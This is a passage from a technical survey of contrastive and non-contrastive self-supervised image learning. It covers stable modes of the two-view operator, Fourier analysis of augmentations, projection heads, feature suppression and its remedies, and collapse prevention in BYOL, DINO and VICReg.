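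$$(Tf)(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X_2)\mid X_1 = x\big].$$

If $f$ never changes between views, $Tf$ equals $f$, and if one view gives no information about $f$ in the other, $Tf$ is a constant. The operator's modes are the functions $\psi$ that $T$ multiplies by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so that $T\psi = \lambda\psi$. For a mode with average zero, $\lambda$ is the correlation between its values in the two views, which is 1 if the mode is perfectly stable and 0 if it is unpredictable.

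Training in this analysis maximises the average of $F(X_1)\cdot F(X_2)$ over encoders $F$ whose $r$ outputs are centred and whitened. Like uniformity, whitening rules out an encoder that maps everything to one point, because its outputs would have no variance. The objective is then a sum of $r$ correlations, and the $r$ most stable modes maximise this sum among all sets of $r$ uncorrelated functions. The best encoder therefore computes those modes, up to a rotation.

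Luthra and colleagues give the example of face photographs with colour augmentation, where the features might preserve whether a person is smiling but lose their hair colour. Suppose that a view misrepresents whether the person is smiling 5% of the time and whether their hair is blond or dark 30% of the time. If the two attributes are independent and evenly split, the correlation between views is $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for the apparent smile and $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for the apparent hair colour. An encoder with one output keeps only the smile, and needs a second output to keep any information about hair.

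### How much of a task survives

Take a task with two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, and write $\eta(x)$ for the expected label given the view $x$. The captured signal $B$ is the part of $\eta$ that a linear function of the features can reproduce, measured by its average square. When a single view always reveals the label, $B$ is simply the share of the task's signal that the features retain. For features at the optimum,

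$$B = \sum_{j=1}^{r}\beta_j^2,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the average of $\eta$ times the $j$-th mode. A task survives if its labels line up with stable modes. In the example, $B$ is 0.81 for smiling, and for hair colour it is 0 with one output and 0.16 with two.

For whitened features, $B$ equals the $R^2$ of a linear probe, so the earlier formula linking $R^2$ to directional CDNV applies to it too. The variance along the line between the class means is 1 in total. The means lie at $\pm\sqrt{B}$, which accounts for $B$ of that variance and leaves an average of $1-B$ within each class. Adding both classes and dividing by the squared distance between the means, $4B$, gives

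$$\tilde V = \frac{2(1-B)}{4B} = \frac{1-B}{2B}.$$

With the spread of both classes counted, this is 0.056 when $B$ is 0.9 and 0.5 when $B$ is 0.5. With unlimited labels, the error of a nearest-centroid classifier is at most $1-B$, or 10% and 50% in these two cases. With $m$ labelled images per class, the bound grows by about $(r-B)/m$, an amount that increases with each extra output and is largest when labels are scarce.

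The tests used CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 labelled attributes. With a moderate number of modes, $B$ was close to 1 for the best-preserved attributes but clearly lower for the average one. For telling men from women with one labelled image per class, the new error bound was 49%, while the earlier bounds were all far above 100%. With one image per class, the new bound can be that low only if $r$ is 1. An $r$ of 1 and a bound of 49% give a $B$ of about 0.81, so the single most stable direction contained most of the information about this label.

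Luthra and colleagues also estimated the stable modes without labels and checked how much of each attribute they contained. For one encoder trained on the faces, their rule kept 2,046 of 2,048 directions, so the two estimates of $B$ were almost guaranteed to agree. The encoders pretrained on ImageNet provide a better test. For I-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden parts of an image, the rule kept 263 of 1,280 directions. Across the ImageNet encoders, the median difference between the two estimates was below 0.05. But the modes came from each encoder's own features, so the experiment can show that labels lie in an encoder's stable directions, but not that training found the most stable functions of the image. None of the encoders was trained with InfoNCE.

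A more basic difficulty is that the theorem requires a gap between the last mode kept and the first one dropped. If views of different images never coincide, every function that is constant across the views of an image has a $\lambda$ of 1. With $N$ images, $N-1$ uncorrelated modes then share the highest value, including any that separate random groups of photographs. Saunshi and colleagues found that a network could nearly always identify the source of a view, so real augmentations may be close to this case. "Most predictable" then has to mean most predictable among the functions that a particular network can easily learn.

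### When every frequency is equally good

Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, worked out such a tie exactly. They describe each image by its Fourier transform, which represents it as a sum of waves. Low frequencies capture broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies fine detail. The power of a frequency is the squared amplitude of its wave.

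They begin with three simple augmentations: a shift that wraps around the edges of the image, a change of brightness and contrast, and a blur that removes all frequencies above a cutoff. A shift moves the waves that make up the image but doesn't change their amplitudes. A change of brightness affects only the zero frequency. A change of contrast multiplies all the amplitudes by the same number, but rescaling the embedding to length 1 undoes this. An encoder that measures the power of some non-zero frequencies below the cutoff can therefore align all the views of an image perfectly.

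It can also spread the images as well as possible. Torralba and Weiss assume stationary images, which means that the statistics are the same at every position. In large images of this kind, the powers of different frequencies are almost independent. If $x_k$ is the Fourier coefficient at frequency $k$ and $g_k$ is its average power over the dataset, the features

$$y_k = \frac{|x_k|^2}{g_k}$$

all have the same variance and are uncorrelated. Such whitened features minimise the spreading term of the loss, a version of InfoNCE that equals the original, up to a constant, when embeddings are Gaussian and batches are very large. (A ResNet-18 reached nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 with either loss, which supports using whitening as a stand-in for uniformity.) In a network with the common ReLU activation, the optimal features are the amplitudes $|x_k|$ divided by $\sqrt{g_k}$.

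An encoder can reach the lowest possible loss by measuring any set of frequencies below the cutoff, whether they capture only fine texture or broad shapes. This is true for noise as well as for photographs, and only the scaling factors $g_k$ change. An encoder can therefore minimise the loss without being useful for recognising anything.

### How harder augmentations choose the frequencies

Adding random noise to the views breaks the tie, because noise disturbs some frequencies more than others. Let $c_k$ be the average squared change in the power of frequency $k$ between two views, divided by the variance of that power across images. It is 0 if the views always agree and 2 if they are unrelated but equally variable.

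For a network with one convolutional layer, Torralba and Weiss show that the best weights divide a fixed amount of variance among the frequencies by waterfilling, a procedure that allocates the variance in small portions, each to the frequency where it lowers the loss most. Each further portion given to the same frequency lowers the loss less, so the variance spreads over several frequencies, but those with a high $c_k$ may get none. For example, if three frequencies have $c_k$ of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.6, then at the temperature they used in their calculations, the first gets 69% of the variance, the second 31% and the third nothing.

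Noise matters least at the frequencies where an image has high power. In photographs, power falls as frequency rises, so the network drops the finest detail. Whitening then amplifies the weaker of the remaining frequencies, so the network is most sensitive to middle frequencies.

Torralba and Weiss trained networks of this kind on six synthetic datasets and on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, mostly in greyscale. With simple augmentations, the first-layer filters became waves, as predicted. A stronger recipe, with crops of random size and shape, flips and nonlinear colour changes, produced localised filters instead, and the resulting features did more than whitening. For most of the simpler augmentations, a nearest-neighbour classifier on CIFAR-10 did much better with trained weights than with random ones. However, a linear transformation that keeps the 32 directions of greatest variance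 and partly whitens them did about as well as the trained weights, with an accuracy of about 47% and no contrastive training.

One run shows the danger of a tie. With shifted crops as the augmentation, accuracy peaked after about 100 passes through the data, then declined as the network moved to higher and higher frequencies, even though the loss kept falling. The theory covers only shallow networks, but it describes how features got worse in this run as optimisation improved.

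### Training on noise

The theory was partly a response to a strange result in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021). Baradad, Wulff and colleagues trained encoders on images with no recognisable objects, then tested them on photographs. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet for a ResNet-50 trained with MoCo v2, an improved version of MoCo.

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
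| ImageNet photographs | 67.5% |
| Photographs of places | 55.6% |
| Four kinds of synthetic image together | 40.1% |
| Output of an untrained image generator | 38.1% |
| Noise with natural spectrum, colours and textures | 35.3% |
| "Dead leaves" (overlapping simple shapes) | 20.0% |
| None (random weights) | 4.4% |

Training on the best synthetic mixture gives more than half the accuracy of training on real photographs. This is less surprising if contrastive training favours largely the same features for noise and for photographs. In the small networks of Torralba and Weiss, noise also worked better when its power spectrum was closer to that of CIFAR-10.

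For deep networks, though, the spectrum can be only part of the explanation. Dead leaves images have a spectrum much like that of photographs, yet they did badly as training data. Baradad and colleagues found that accuracy correlated only weakly with the spectrum when the spectrum was within the natural range. Having colours similar to those of photographs helped more, and so did diversity. Datasets that covered more of the variety in ImageNet did better, even if many of their images looked like no photograph at all. Accuracy was also highest when two crops of an image differed by an intermediate amount. Crops that differed more had too little in common to be a useful pair. Tian and colleagues found a similar rise and fall for augmentation strength.

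### What an invariance costs

If training keeps what views share, choosing an augmentation means choosing what to discard. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, added random rotations to MoCo's augmentations on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Linear-probe accuracy at identifying which of four orientations an image was in fell from 61.1% to 43.3%, and accuracy on the object classes fell from 81.0% to 79.4%.

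They also tried rotating both views by the same angle. Training then no longer pushed the encoder to discard the angle, but accuracy at identifying it rose only to 45.5%. A property can therefore survive the augmentations and still be missing from the features, perhaps because the network can match the views without it.

An experiment in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson and Gouk, 2021) shows the choice between invariances more starkly. They trained the same network on ImageNet with three sets of augmentations: crops and flips only ("spatial"), colour changes and blur only ("appearance"), and the usual combination. The last column of the table gives results for the joined features of all three networks. Recognition scores are accuracies, while the scores for faces and poses are $R^2$.

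| Test | Usual | Spatial | Appearance | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 92% | 84% | 95% |
| Flower species | 83% | 74% | 20% | 81% |
| Facial landmarks (300W) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Facial landmarks (CelebA) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Body pose | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The network trained to ignore colour did no better than one with random weights at recognising flowers, which depends on colour. On 300W, where the task of finding the corners of the eyes and mouth depends on position, it did much better than a network trained the usual way. On body pose, the difference between the two specialised networks was too small to tell which was better.

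The learned invariances also extended to real changes that the augmentations only imitate. Photographs of one object from different viewpoints had an average similarity of 0.88 in the spatial network and 0.64 in the appearance network. But the appearance network's poor recognition scores may have a second cause. Without cropping, two views have the same layout and are easy to match, and Chen and colleagues had already found that easy matching tasks produce weak features.

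### Keeping what the augmentations remove

Xiao and colleagues proposed leave-one-out contrastive learning (LooC), a way to train with an augmentation without losing the information it alters. LooC attaches several projection heads to one encoder. One head learns to ignore every augmentation, and each of the others corresponds to one augmentation. For the rotation head, for example, positive pairs have the same rotation but different colours. Views of the same image with a different rotation count as negatives, so the head can succeed only if the encoder records the rotation.

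With LooC, accuracy on the rotation test rose to 65.2%, higher than when training included no rotated images, and accuracy on the object classes was 80.2%. On iNaturalist, which has 1,010 species, a version of LooC covering colour and rotation scored 44.0%. MoCo scored 36.2%, but it had trained without rotation. Adding rotation raised accuracy from 29.2% to 34.2% on objects photographed from unusual angles, but lowered it from 48.2% to 42.7% on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images.

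A later variant by Zhang and Ma, as Rusak and colleagues describe it, uses nested sets of augmentations and applies a loss at several depths of the network. It also gives the head the settings of each augmentation, so the network can match the views without discarding information about the change. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) adapts the idea to music. It applies augmentations at random and records which ones each clip received, whereas LooC makes an extra view for each augmentation. Each augmentation has its own space, where two versions of a clip form a positive pair only if neither received that augmentation.

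Joining separately trained networks is simpler but takes more compute. Ericsson and Gouk's joined features did well on every test, but joining three networks trained with the usual recipe also beat using one. On the CelebA landmarks, three usual networks scored 0.67, almost matching the 0.68 for three networks with different invariances. On 300W they scored 0.52 against 0.65, so the variety of invariances clearly helped there.

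### Why features before the projection head transfer better

Discarding the projection head after training is already a crude way of keeping information that the loss would remove. Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (*Guillotine Regularization*, 2022) placed linear probes at different layers of several self-supervised networks and found that ImageNet accuracy could be 30 percentage points higher before the head than at its output. In a network trained on ImageNet's labels, however, accuracy on those labels was higher at the head's output.

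They attribute the gap to a mismatch between the training task and the later one. The last layers specialise in the training task, so the best layer to use depends on the later task. When they trained a network on the labels of 250 ImageNet classes, the last layer worked best for those classes, but the layer before the head worked best for the other 750. Some properties of rendered objects were easiest to read several layers before the end.

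Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, explains how a head can protect the features. Suppose the task is to identify cat breeds by coat colour, but the augmentations change colours. Without a head, the loss pushes the encoder itself to ignore colour. If a linear head multiplies the features $z$ by a matrix $W$, the similarity of two views becomes $z^\top W^\top W z'$. The head can then satisfy the loss by giving colour a weight of zero, while colour remains in $z$. Nonlinear heads can vary these weights across regions of the feature space. Chaudhry's theorems about this reweighting prove that suitable heads exist, but they don't show that training finds them.

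Several experiments support this account. *Towards Good Practices in Self-supervised Representation Learning* (2020) reports that images can be reconstructed much better from features before the head than from features after it. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) proposes that the head selects a subspace where the loss applies, leaving the encoder free to keep general features outside it. Its method, which treats the head as part of the loss and optimises it separately, outperformed SimCLR.

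Still, a head that ignores colour allows the encoder to keep it but does not require it to. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024) suggests why the encoder keeps such features. In linear networks, training weights features more unequally with each layer, so earlier layers represent them more evenly. This evenness helps most when the augmentations heavily distort a feature that the later task needs, or when the feature is weak in the training data. A fixed head that only reweights the features performed about as well as a trained one, so unequal weighting may explain much of the head's benefit.

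A rival explanation concerns how many directions the features use, regardless of what information they carry. In dimensional collapse, the embeddings vary along only a few of the available directions. Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* that collapse mainly affects the last layer before the loss function. If the network has a projection head, that layer is part of the head, which researchers discard after training. Without a head, it is part of the encoder. Their analysis treats the layers as linear. They tested their explanation by regularising only the last layer's weights, which improved SimCLR by more than one point on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and worked better than regularising the whole network.

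The newest proposal is that the projection head learns which objects tend to appear together, so the encoder doesn't have to. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Aubret, Triesch and Teulière, 2026) uses a pretrained classifier to estimate that about 15% of the positive pairs cropped from ImageNet show different things, such as a mug in one view and food in the other. Both views come from the same meal, so the loss rewards features that place mugs near food. If the head learns this association, the encoder can still distinguish mugs from food.

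To test this, they cut objects out of their backgrounds and compared the similarities between object categories with how often those categories appear together in photographs. For DINO, the rank correlation was 0.09 in the encoder's output and 0.33 in one layer of the head. For BYOL, another method without negatives, training with a nonlinear head rather than a linear one raised the correlation from 0.02 to 0.23. There were a few exceptions to this pattern, and the correlation was usually low in the head's final layer, so it does not rise steadily through the head towards the loss.

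These explanations are compatible, but one result favours the mismatch account over the purely geometric one. Bordes and colleagues found that the best layer moved towards the end of the head when they chose positive pairs to suit the later task. If the last layers were worse only because they use fewer directions, changing what the pairs have in common should matter much less. The finding also affects how to interpret tests of the two-view operator, because the theory describes the output that the loss acts on, whereas Luthra and colleagues measured features from before the head. Those features may still support tasks that, under the theory, the output would not.

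## Feature suppression

Feature suppression occurs when an encoder fails to represent a feature even though both views contain it and no augmentation disturbs it. This can happen when something else in the image already identifies the positive, because learning more about the image then barely lowers the loss.

Suppose someone pastes a handwritten 7 onto the photograph of the dog on the beach and a different handwritten digit onto every other photograph. Both views show the dog and the same 7, so an encoder that recognises the handwriting can match them without registering the dog. The dog is also a reliable way to match the views, but the digit is easier to use. Invariance is different, because there an encoder discards a feature such as colour when the augmentations change it. Gentler augmentations can restore a feature lost that way, but they leave the digit easier to use than the dog.

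### Experiments with competing features

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2021) overlaid a digit from MNIST on each ImageNet photograph, repeated it at nine fixed positions and applied SimCLR's usual augmentations. As they drew from a larger set of digit images, each digit identified its photograph better, and the features got better at classifying digits and much worse at classifying ImageNet's objects. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head made almost no difference. A network trained on ImageNet's labels kept its accuracy, but the digits did not help predict those labels.

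In another test, they placed two digits on a blank canvas 112 pixels wide. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on the small digit.

| Width of the other digit | SimCLR, $\tau=0.2$ | SimCLR, $\tau=0.05$ | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| 50 pixels | 87.5% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| 60 pixels | 24.9% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
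| 80 pixels | 20.3% | 39.9% | 99.0% |

An untrained network scored about 16.5%, so at the higher temperature SimCLR learned almost nothing about the small digit once the other digit was three times as wide. Accuracy on the larger digit stayed above 97% throughout. SimCLR still reached 98.9% after training on canvases with eight digits of equal size, so crowding doesn't explain the loss. *Whence the Voice?* (2026) describes a similar effect in video with two sound sources, where the source that matches the picture better at the start of training suppresses the other.

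The third test measured how much competing information is needed to suppress image features. Chen, Luo and Li gave each image extra channels containing a random binary number, which was identical in both views. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely. With 10 bits there are 1,024 possible codes, so in a batch of 1,024 images each one shares its code with about one other on average. With 15 bits, only 3% of images share their code with any other, so the code alone is nearly enough to match the two views. Every extra bit doubles the batch size needed to keep the code equally ambiguous, and at 30 bits the batch would need more than a billion images. The encoder was a ResNet-18, the same kind of network that had ignored the hash pixels. It may have used the code here because these channels repeat it at every position in the image.

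### Why a low loss permits it

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) formally defines feature suppression. An encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of embeddings is the same for every value of that feature. For example, an encoder that suppresses the kind of object gives dogs and boats the same distribution of embeddings. An encoder distinguishes a feature if the embeddings for different values occupy separate regions of the sphere.

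They proved that both kinds of encoder can reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss in the limit of many negatives. Suppose that the digit and the object vary independently, and that each corresponds to a point distributed uniformly over a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding sphere. An encoder that outputs only the digit's point is perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform, and so is one that outputs only the object's point. By Wang and Isola's theorem, both are optimal, even though the first suppresses the object. The premise is demanding, because a feature with only ten values cannot fill a sphere, so an encoder would also have to represent something else, such as the details of the handwriting. But when the premise holds, better optimisation cannot rule out suppression.

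To test whether this happens in practice, Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of artificial images with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at colour but worse at shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with pasted digits, those with a lower loss tended to recognise digits better and objects worse. Seven is a small sample, but the pattern agrees with the experiments by Chen, Luo and Li.

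### Harder negatives and other remedies

An encoder that relies on colour should struggle with negatives of the same colour, so training on them might force it to learn shape. Robinson and colleagues made the negatives harder by lowering the temperature and, separately, by sampling similar images more often. On the Trifeature dataset, both methods led the encoder to represent shape and texture better but colour worse.

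They also proved that an extreme version of this strategy reverses the problem. If every comparison involves images of a single colour, the loss is lowest when the embeddings of the red images alone cover the sphere evenly, and those of the blue images do too. Red and blue images then have the same distribution of embeddings, so the encoder has suppressed colour.

Their remedy, implicit feature modification, makes the task harder without choosing a feature in advance. It moves the embedding of the positive away from the image and those of the negatives towards it, which weakens whatever the encoder currently uses to tell them apart. In the loss, this amounts to subtracting a small number $\varepsilon$ from the positive's similarity and adding it to every negative's:

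$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon = -\log\frac{e^{(s_+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s_+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{(s_i+\varepsilon)/\tau}}.$$

Training uses the average of this loss and the ordinary one. For the dog on the beach, with a temperature of 0.1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the modified loss is 0.13 and the ordinary loss is 0.02, so an encoder that has almost solved the task still has something to learn.

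Dividing the numerator and denominator by the positive's term shows that the change is equivalent to counting each negative $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times, or 7.4 times in this example. With very many negatives, this only adds the constant $2\varepsilon/\tau$ to the loss, so the theorem's suppressing encoders remain optimal. Any benefit must come from how training proceeds with a limited number of negatives.

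On Trifeature, the method improved the representation of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of MoCo v2 from 80.4% to 81.1%, averaged over five runs. On medical images from a study of chronic lung disease, it raised the $R^2$ for predicting how much air a patient can breathe out in one second from 0.566 to 0.615, but some of the other improvements on those images were not statistically significant.

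The newest remedy, proposed by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, changes the loss more thoroughly. It maximises the spread between images relative to the spread between views of the same image, summed over all directions of the embedding. They tested it on two classes of points that formed curves in two coordinates, with 16 further coordinates of noise. The augmentation changed the noise only slightly, so the noise could identify each point. A nearest-neighbour classifier scored 85.3% with their method and 58.0% with SimCLR, but this was a single run. They also pretrained encoders on images of white blood cells and fine-tuned them to detect a rare leukaemia. Their method classified 18 of 24 new patients correctly, compared with 17 for VICReg and 16 for SimCLR, but these differences are too small to establish an advantage.

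### Which solution training finds

The theorem by Robinson and colleagues does not explain why training would choose an encoder that suppresses useful features. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) studies this question for linear encoders trained with the spectral contrastive loss. The paper proves that, among all encoders with the lowest training loss, the one with the smallest weights (the minimum-norm solution) suppresses the class in two situations.

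One cause is an embedding with too few dimensions. Suppose the images show dogs or cats, fluffy or not, on grass or in a forest, and that the variances of these features are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. With three dimensions, the minimum-norm encoder uses one for a constant, because this loss does not centre the embeddings. It uses the other two for the background and the fluffiness, so it does not encode the difference between dogs and cats. Other encoders with the same training loss encode the class. In simulations, gradient descent behaved like the minimum-norm solution, and the encoder's response to the class fell once an irrelevant feature had greater variance.

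The other cause is imperfect augmentation. If the augmentations disturb the class slightly but leave irrelevant features unchanged, and those features vary so much that each image has its own, the minimum-norm encoder ignores the class no matter how many dimensions it has. The remedy is to disrupt the irrelevant features, as colour distortion does to the palette shared by two crops of an image. But Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, warn that hand-designed augmentations do not work for all datasets and tasks.

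Xue and colleagues tested the first cause by adding two random bits to CIFAR-10 images. Widening a ResNet-18, which also enlarged its embedding, raised accuracy on the ten classes from 34.4% to 76.7%. Some of that gain is probably not due to less suppression, because a wider network would be expected to do better without the bits too. On MNIST, a larger embedding helped when there were few random bits but not when there were 15, which fits the second theorem.

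Xue and colleagues found a related failure, class collapse, in supervised contrastive training, where any two images of a class form a positive pair. The encoder can then lose distinctions within the class, such as whether a dog is fluffy. The labels make these distinctions useless for training, whereas in feature suppression the encoder can lose the class itself, even though it would help to match the views. As with feature suppression, some encoders with the lowest loss avoid the problem, but the minimum-norm one does not. When they trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, its accuracy on the 100 finer classes rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, as the network learned the finer distinctions and later lost them.

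Adding the supervised and unsupervised losses reduced both problems, though it requires labels. On CIFAR-100 with one random bit, the combination scored 63.9% on the broad categories, compared with 52.3% for unsupervised training alone. It scored 35.7% on the finer classes, compared with 28.1% for supervised training alone.

Gradient descent on contrastive losses is only conjectured to prefer simple solutions of this kind, and the theorems cover only linear encoders. Training details also matter. In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) trained two ResNet-18 encoders, one with SimCLR and one with MoCo v2, on CIFAR-10 images with an MNIST digit in an extra channel. The SimCLR encoder scored 10% on the CIFAR-10 classes, no better than guessing, while the MoCo v2 encoder scored 77%. Both recognised the digits at least 98% of the time.

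### Larger models and better data

Large models trained on images and captions are also vulnerable. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, pasted a number made of MNIST digits onto each photograph and added the same number to its captions. They fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. They tested, without the numbers, how well each model matched photographs to captions. The score is the sum of six success rates, each a percentage, so the maximum is 600.

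| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With feature modification | With caption reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 495.2 | 463.6 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 235.5 | 223.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 274.6 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 71.3 |

After fine-tuning with matching numbers in the photographs and captions, CLIP did worse than before any fine-tuning, so its extensive pretraining had not protected the features it already had. CLIP's score did not fall when the numbers appeared only in the photographs or only in the captions, which means the damage came from the match between them rather than from their presence alone. The remedy by Robinson and colleagues helped CLIP but not VSE++. Adding a loss that reconstructs the caption's meaning from its embedding helped both, though neither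 recovered fully.

Evidence about suppression in ordinary image-text data is harder to interpret. Zhang, Lan and colleagues found that a large version of CLIP scored 20.0% on average on MMVP, a benchmark of visual details that CLIP tends to miss, such as which way a rabbit is facing. They then trained further encoders in stages, taking negatives only from images that the earlier stages had grouped together, and joined the embeddings from all stages. This raised the score to 32.6%. But captions seldom mention which way a rabbit is facing. If the caption omits the detail, the two views do not share it, so its absence from the features is not suppression in the strict sense.

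Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, tested the role of data more directly by adding a large amount of speech to the training data of a model that matches audio to text. The model's accuracy at recognising spoken keywords rose from 13.3% to 89.4%, but its accuracy on emotions fell from 34.8% to 21.1%. Further training on 29,428 clips whose captions named an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter left emotion accuracy at 21.0%. The model could match a caption such as "a man yelling, ducks nearby" to its clip by the ducks alone, without learning what yelling sounds like.

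Training instead on 7,442 clips of actors speaking the same twelve sentences with different emotions raised the score to 50.8%. This comparison favours the smaller dataset because the test also used actors speaking fixed sentences. Tonmoy therefore replaced the captions on the 29,428 clips with 16 standard ones, such as "speech in an angry tone". Emotion recognition rose from 22.1% with the original captions to 31.0%, and it improved in all three runs. On a test with improvised speech, the gain was only about two points. Keyword accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.3%, a milder form of the trade-off that Robinson and colleagues had found with harder negatives.

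More data therefore helps if it makes the easy feature insufficient. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) reach a similar conclusion for supervised learning. In their theory, a network given more data moves from a simple feature to a complex one only when the improvement in its predictions outweighs the added complexity. If a pasted number always identifies the photograph, adding more photographs with pasted numbers does little to make the network learn about dogs.

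### Whether instance discrimination is to blame

Networks trained on labels also rely on shortcuts. In 2020, Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that joined a handwritten 0 to a car or a handwritten 1 to a truck, so either half revealed the label. Every network's predictions depended only on the digit, and larger networks did no better. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the most important components of networks trained on this task do respond to the vehicle, so a network can apparently encode a feature that doesn't affect its predictions. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a milder version of the problem as general to feature learning. Features learned first tend to dominate a network's representation, and pretraining the network on the harder feature reduces this imbalance.

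Feature suppression therefore also occurs outside instance discrimination, but instance discrimination is unusually prone to it. Picking one image out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of information, about as many as sorting an image into one of 1,000 equally common classes. In classification, those bits have to be about the label, which is why a digit unrelated to the label did no harm in the supervised test by Chen, Luo and Li. Instance discrimination can be solved with any 10 bits that survive the augmentations.

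Removing the negatives does not seem to solve the problem. In preliminary tests, Chen, Luo and Li found that adding random bits also harmed BYOL, which uses no negatives. The bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, probably because the image cannot be reconstructed from the bits alone.

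## Learning without comparing images

BYOL is one of several methods that learn good features without explicit negatives. Each still needs a way to stop the encoder from giving every image the same embedding. The differences between these safeguards matter less than one might expect from their names.

### Avoiding collapse without negatives

Alignment alone would allow the embeddings to collapse to a single point. BYOL and SimSiam prevent this by treating the two views differently. One view goes through the encoder and then through a small network, the predictor, whose output should match the embedding of the other view. Training treats that embedding as a fixed target and sends no gradient through it. In SimSiam the target comes from the same encoder, and in BYOL it comes from a copy, often called the teacher, whose weights slowly follow the encoder's.

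A model with one number per image shows why the asymmetry matters. Let each image be a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and let each view add independent noise with variance 0.25. The encoder multiplies a view by $w$, and the predictor multiplies the result by $p$. With half the squared error as the loss and the target held fixed, gradient descent in small steps gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = p\,w\,(1-1.25p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = w^2(1-1.25p).$$

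The encoder's weight $w$ grows while the predictor's weight $p$ is below 0.8, and both stop changing once $p$ reaches 0.8. Starting from $w=0.5$ and $p=0.1$, training ends at $w=0.94$. If the predictor is removed ($p$ fixed at 1) or the gradient flows through the target, $w$ shrinks to zero. Even with the predictor in place and the target's gradient blocked, training collapses if it starts from $w=0.5$ and $p=1$. The collapsed encoder always has the lowest loss, so these methods work because of the path that training takes. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, note that image encoders of this type fall to chance-level accuracy without the predictor and the teacher.

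SwAV and DINO use targets that resemble class labels. The network compares each view with a set of learned vectors called prototypes and outputs a probability for each. SwAV computes these targets with a procedure that makes each batch use all the prototypes about equally, then trains the network to predict one view's target from the other view. DINO trains a student network to match the probabilities of a teacher. If $q(I)$ is the teacher's output for an image and $p(I_m)$ the student's output for a crop of it, the loss is

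$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum_m q(I)\cdot\log p(I_m).$$

The original DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores so that no single prototype dominates, and sharpens the teacher's probabilities so that they do not all become equal. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (Garrido, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes clustering methods as contrasting prototypes instead of images.

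Barlow Twins and VICReg rely on the statistics of a batch. Barlow Twins standardises each dimension of the embedding, then trains it to correlate with itself across the two views and not with any other dimension. VICReg has three separate terms. If $Z$ and $Z'$ hold the embeddings of the two views, with $z_i$ and $z'_i$ for image $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VICReg}} = \lambda\sum_i\|z_i-z'_i\|^2 + \mu\big[v(Z)+v(Z')\big] + \nu\big[c(Z)+c(Z')\big].$$

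- The first term is the squared distance between the two views, as in the alignment metric.
- The variance term $v$ penalises every dimension whose standard deviation across the batch is below 1. An encoder that maps everything to one point pays the full penalty.
- The covariance term $c$ adds up the squared covariances between different dimensions, which stops them from repeating one another.

The constants $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\nu$ weight the three terms. Like InfoNCE, VICReg does not determine which image goes where. If the circle holding the four images is enlarged to radius $\sqrt2$, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0, so all three terms are zero when the views of each image coincide. This is true whether the order around the circle is cat, cat, dog, dog or cat, dog, cat, dog. Dropping negatives therefore does not explain why classes form.

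### Comparing dimensions instead of images

Garrido and colleagues showed that a penalty on similar images and a penalty on correlated dimensions are almost the same thing. Suppose a batch has $N$ images and the embedding has $M$ dimensions. Write $r_a$ for the list of values that dimension $a$ takes across the batch. The two penalties are

$$L_{\text{images}}=\sum_{i\neq j}(z_i\cdot z_j)^2, \qquad L_{\text{dims}}=\sum_{a\neq b}(r_a\cdot r_b)^2.$$

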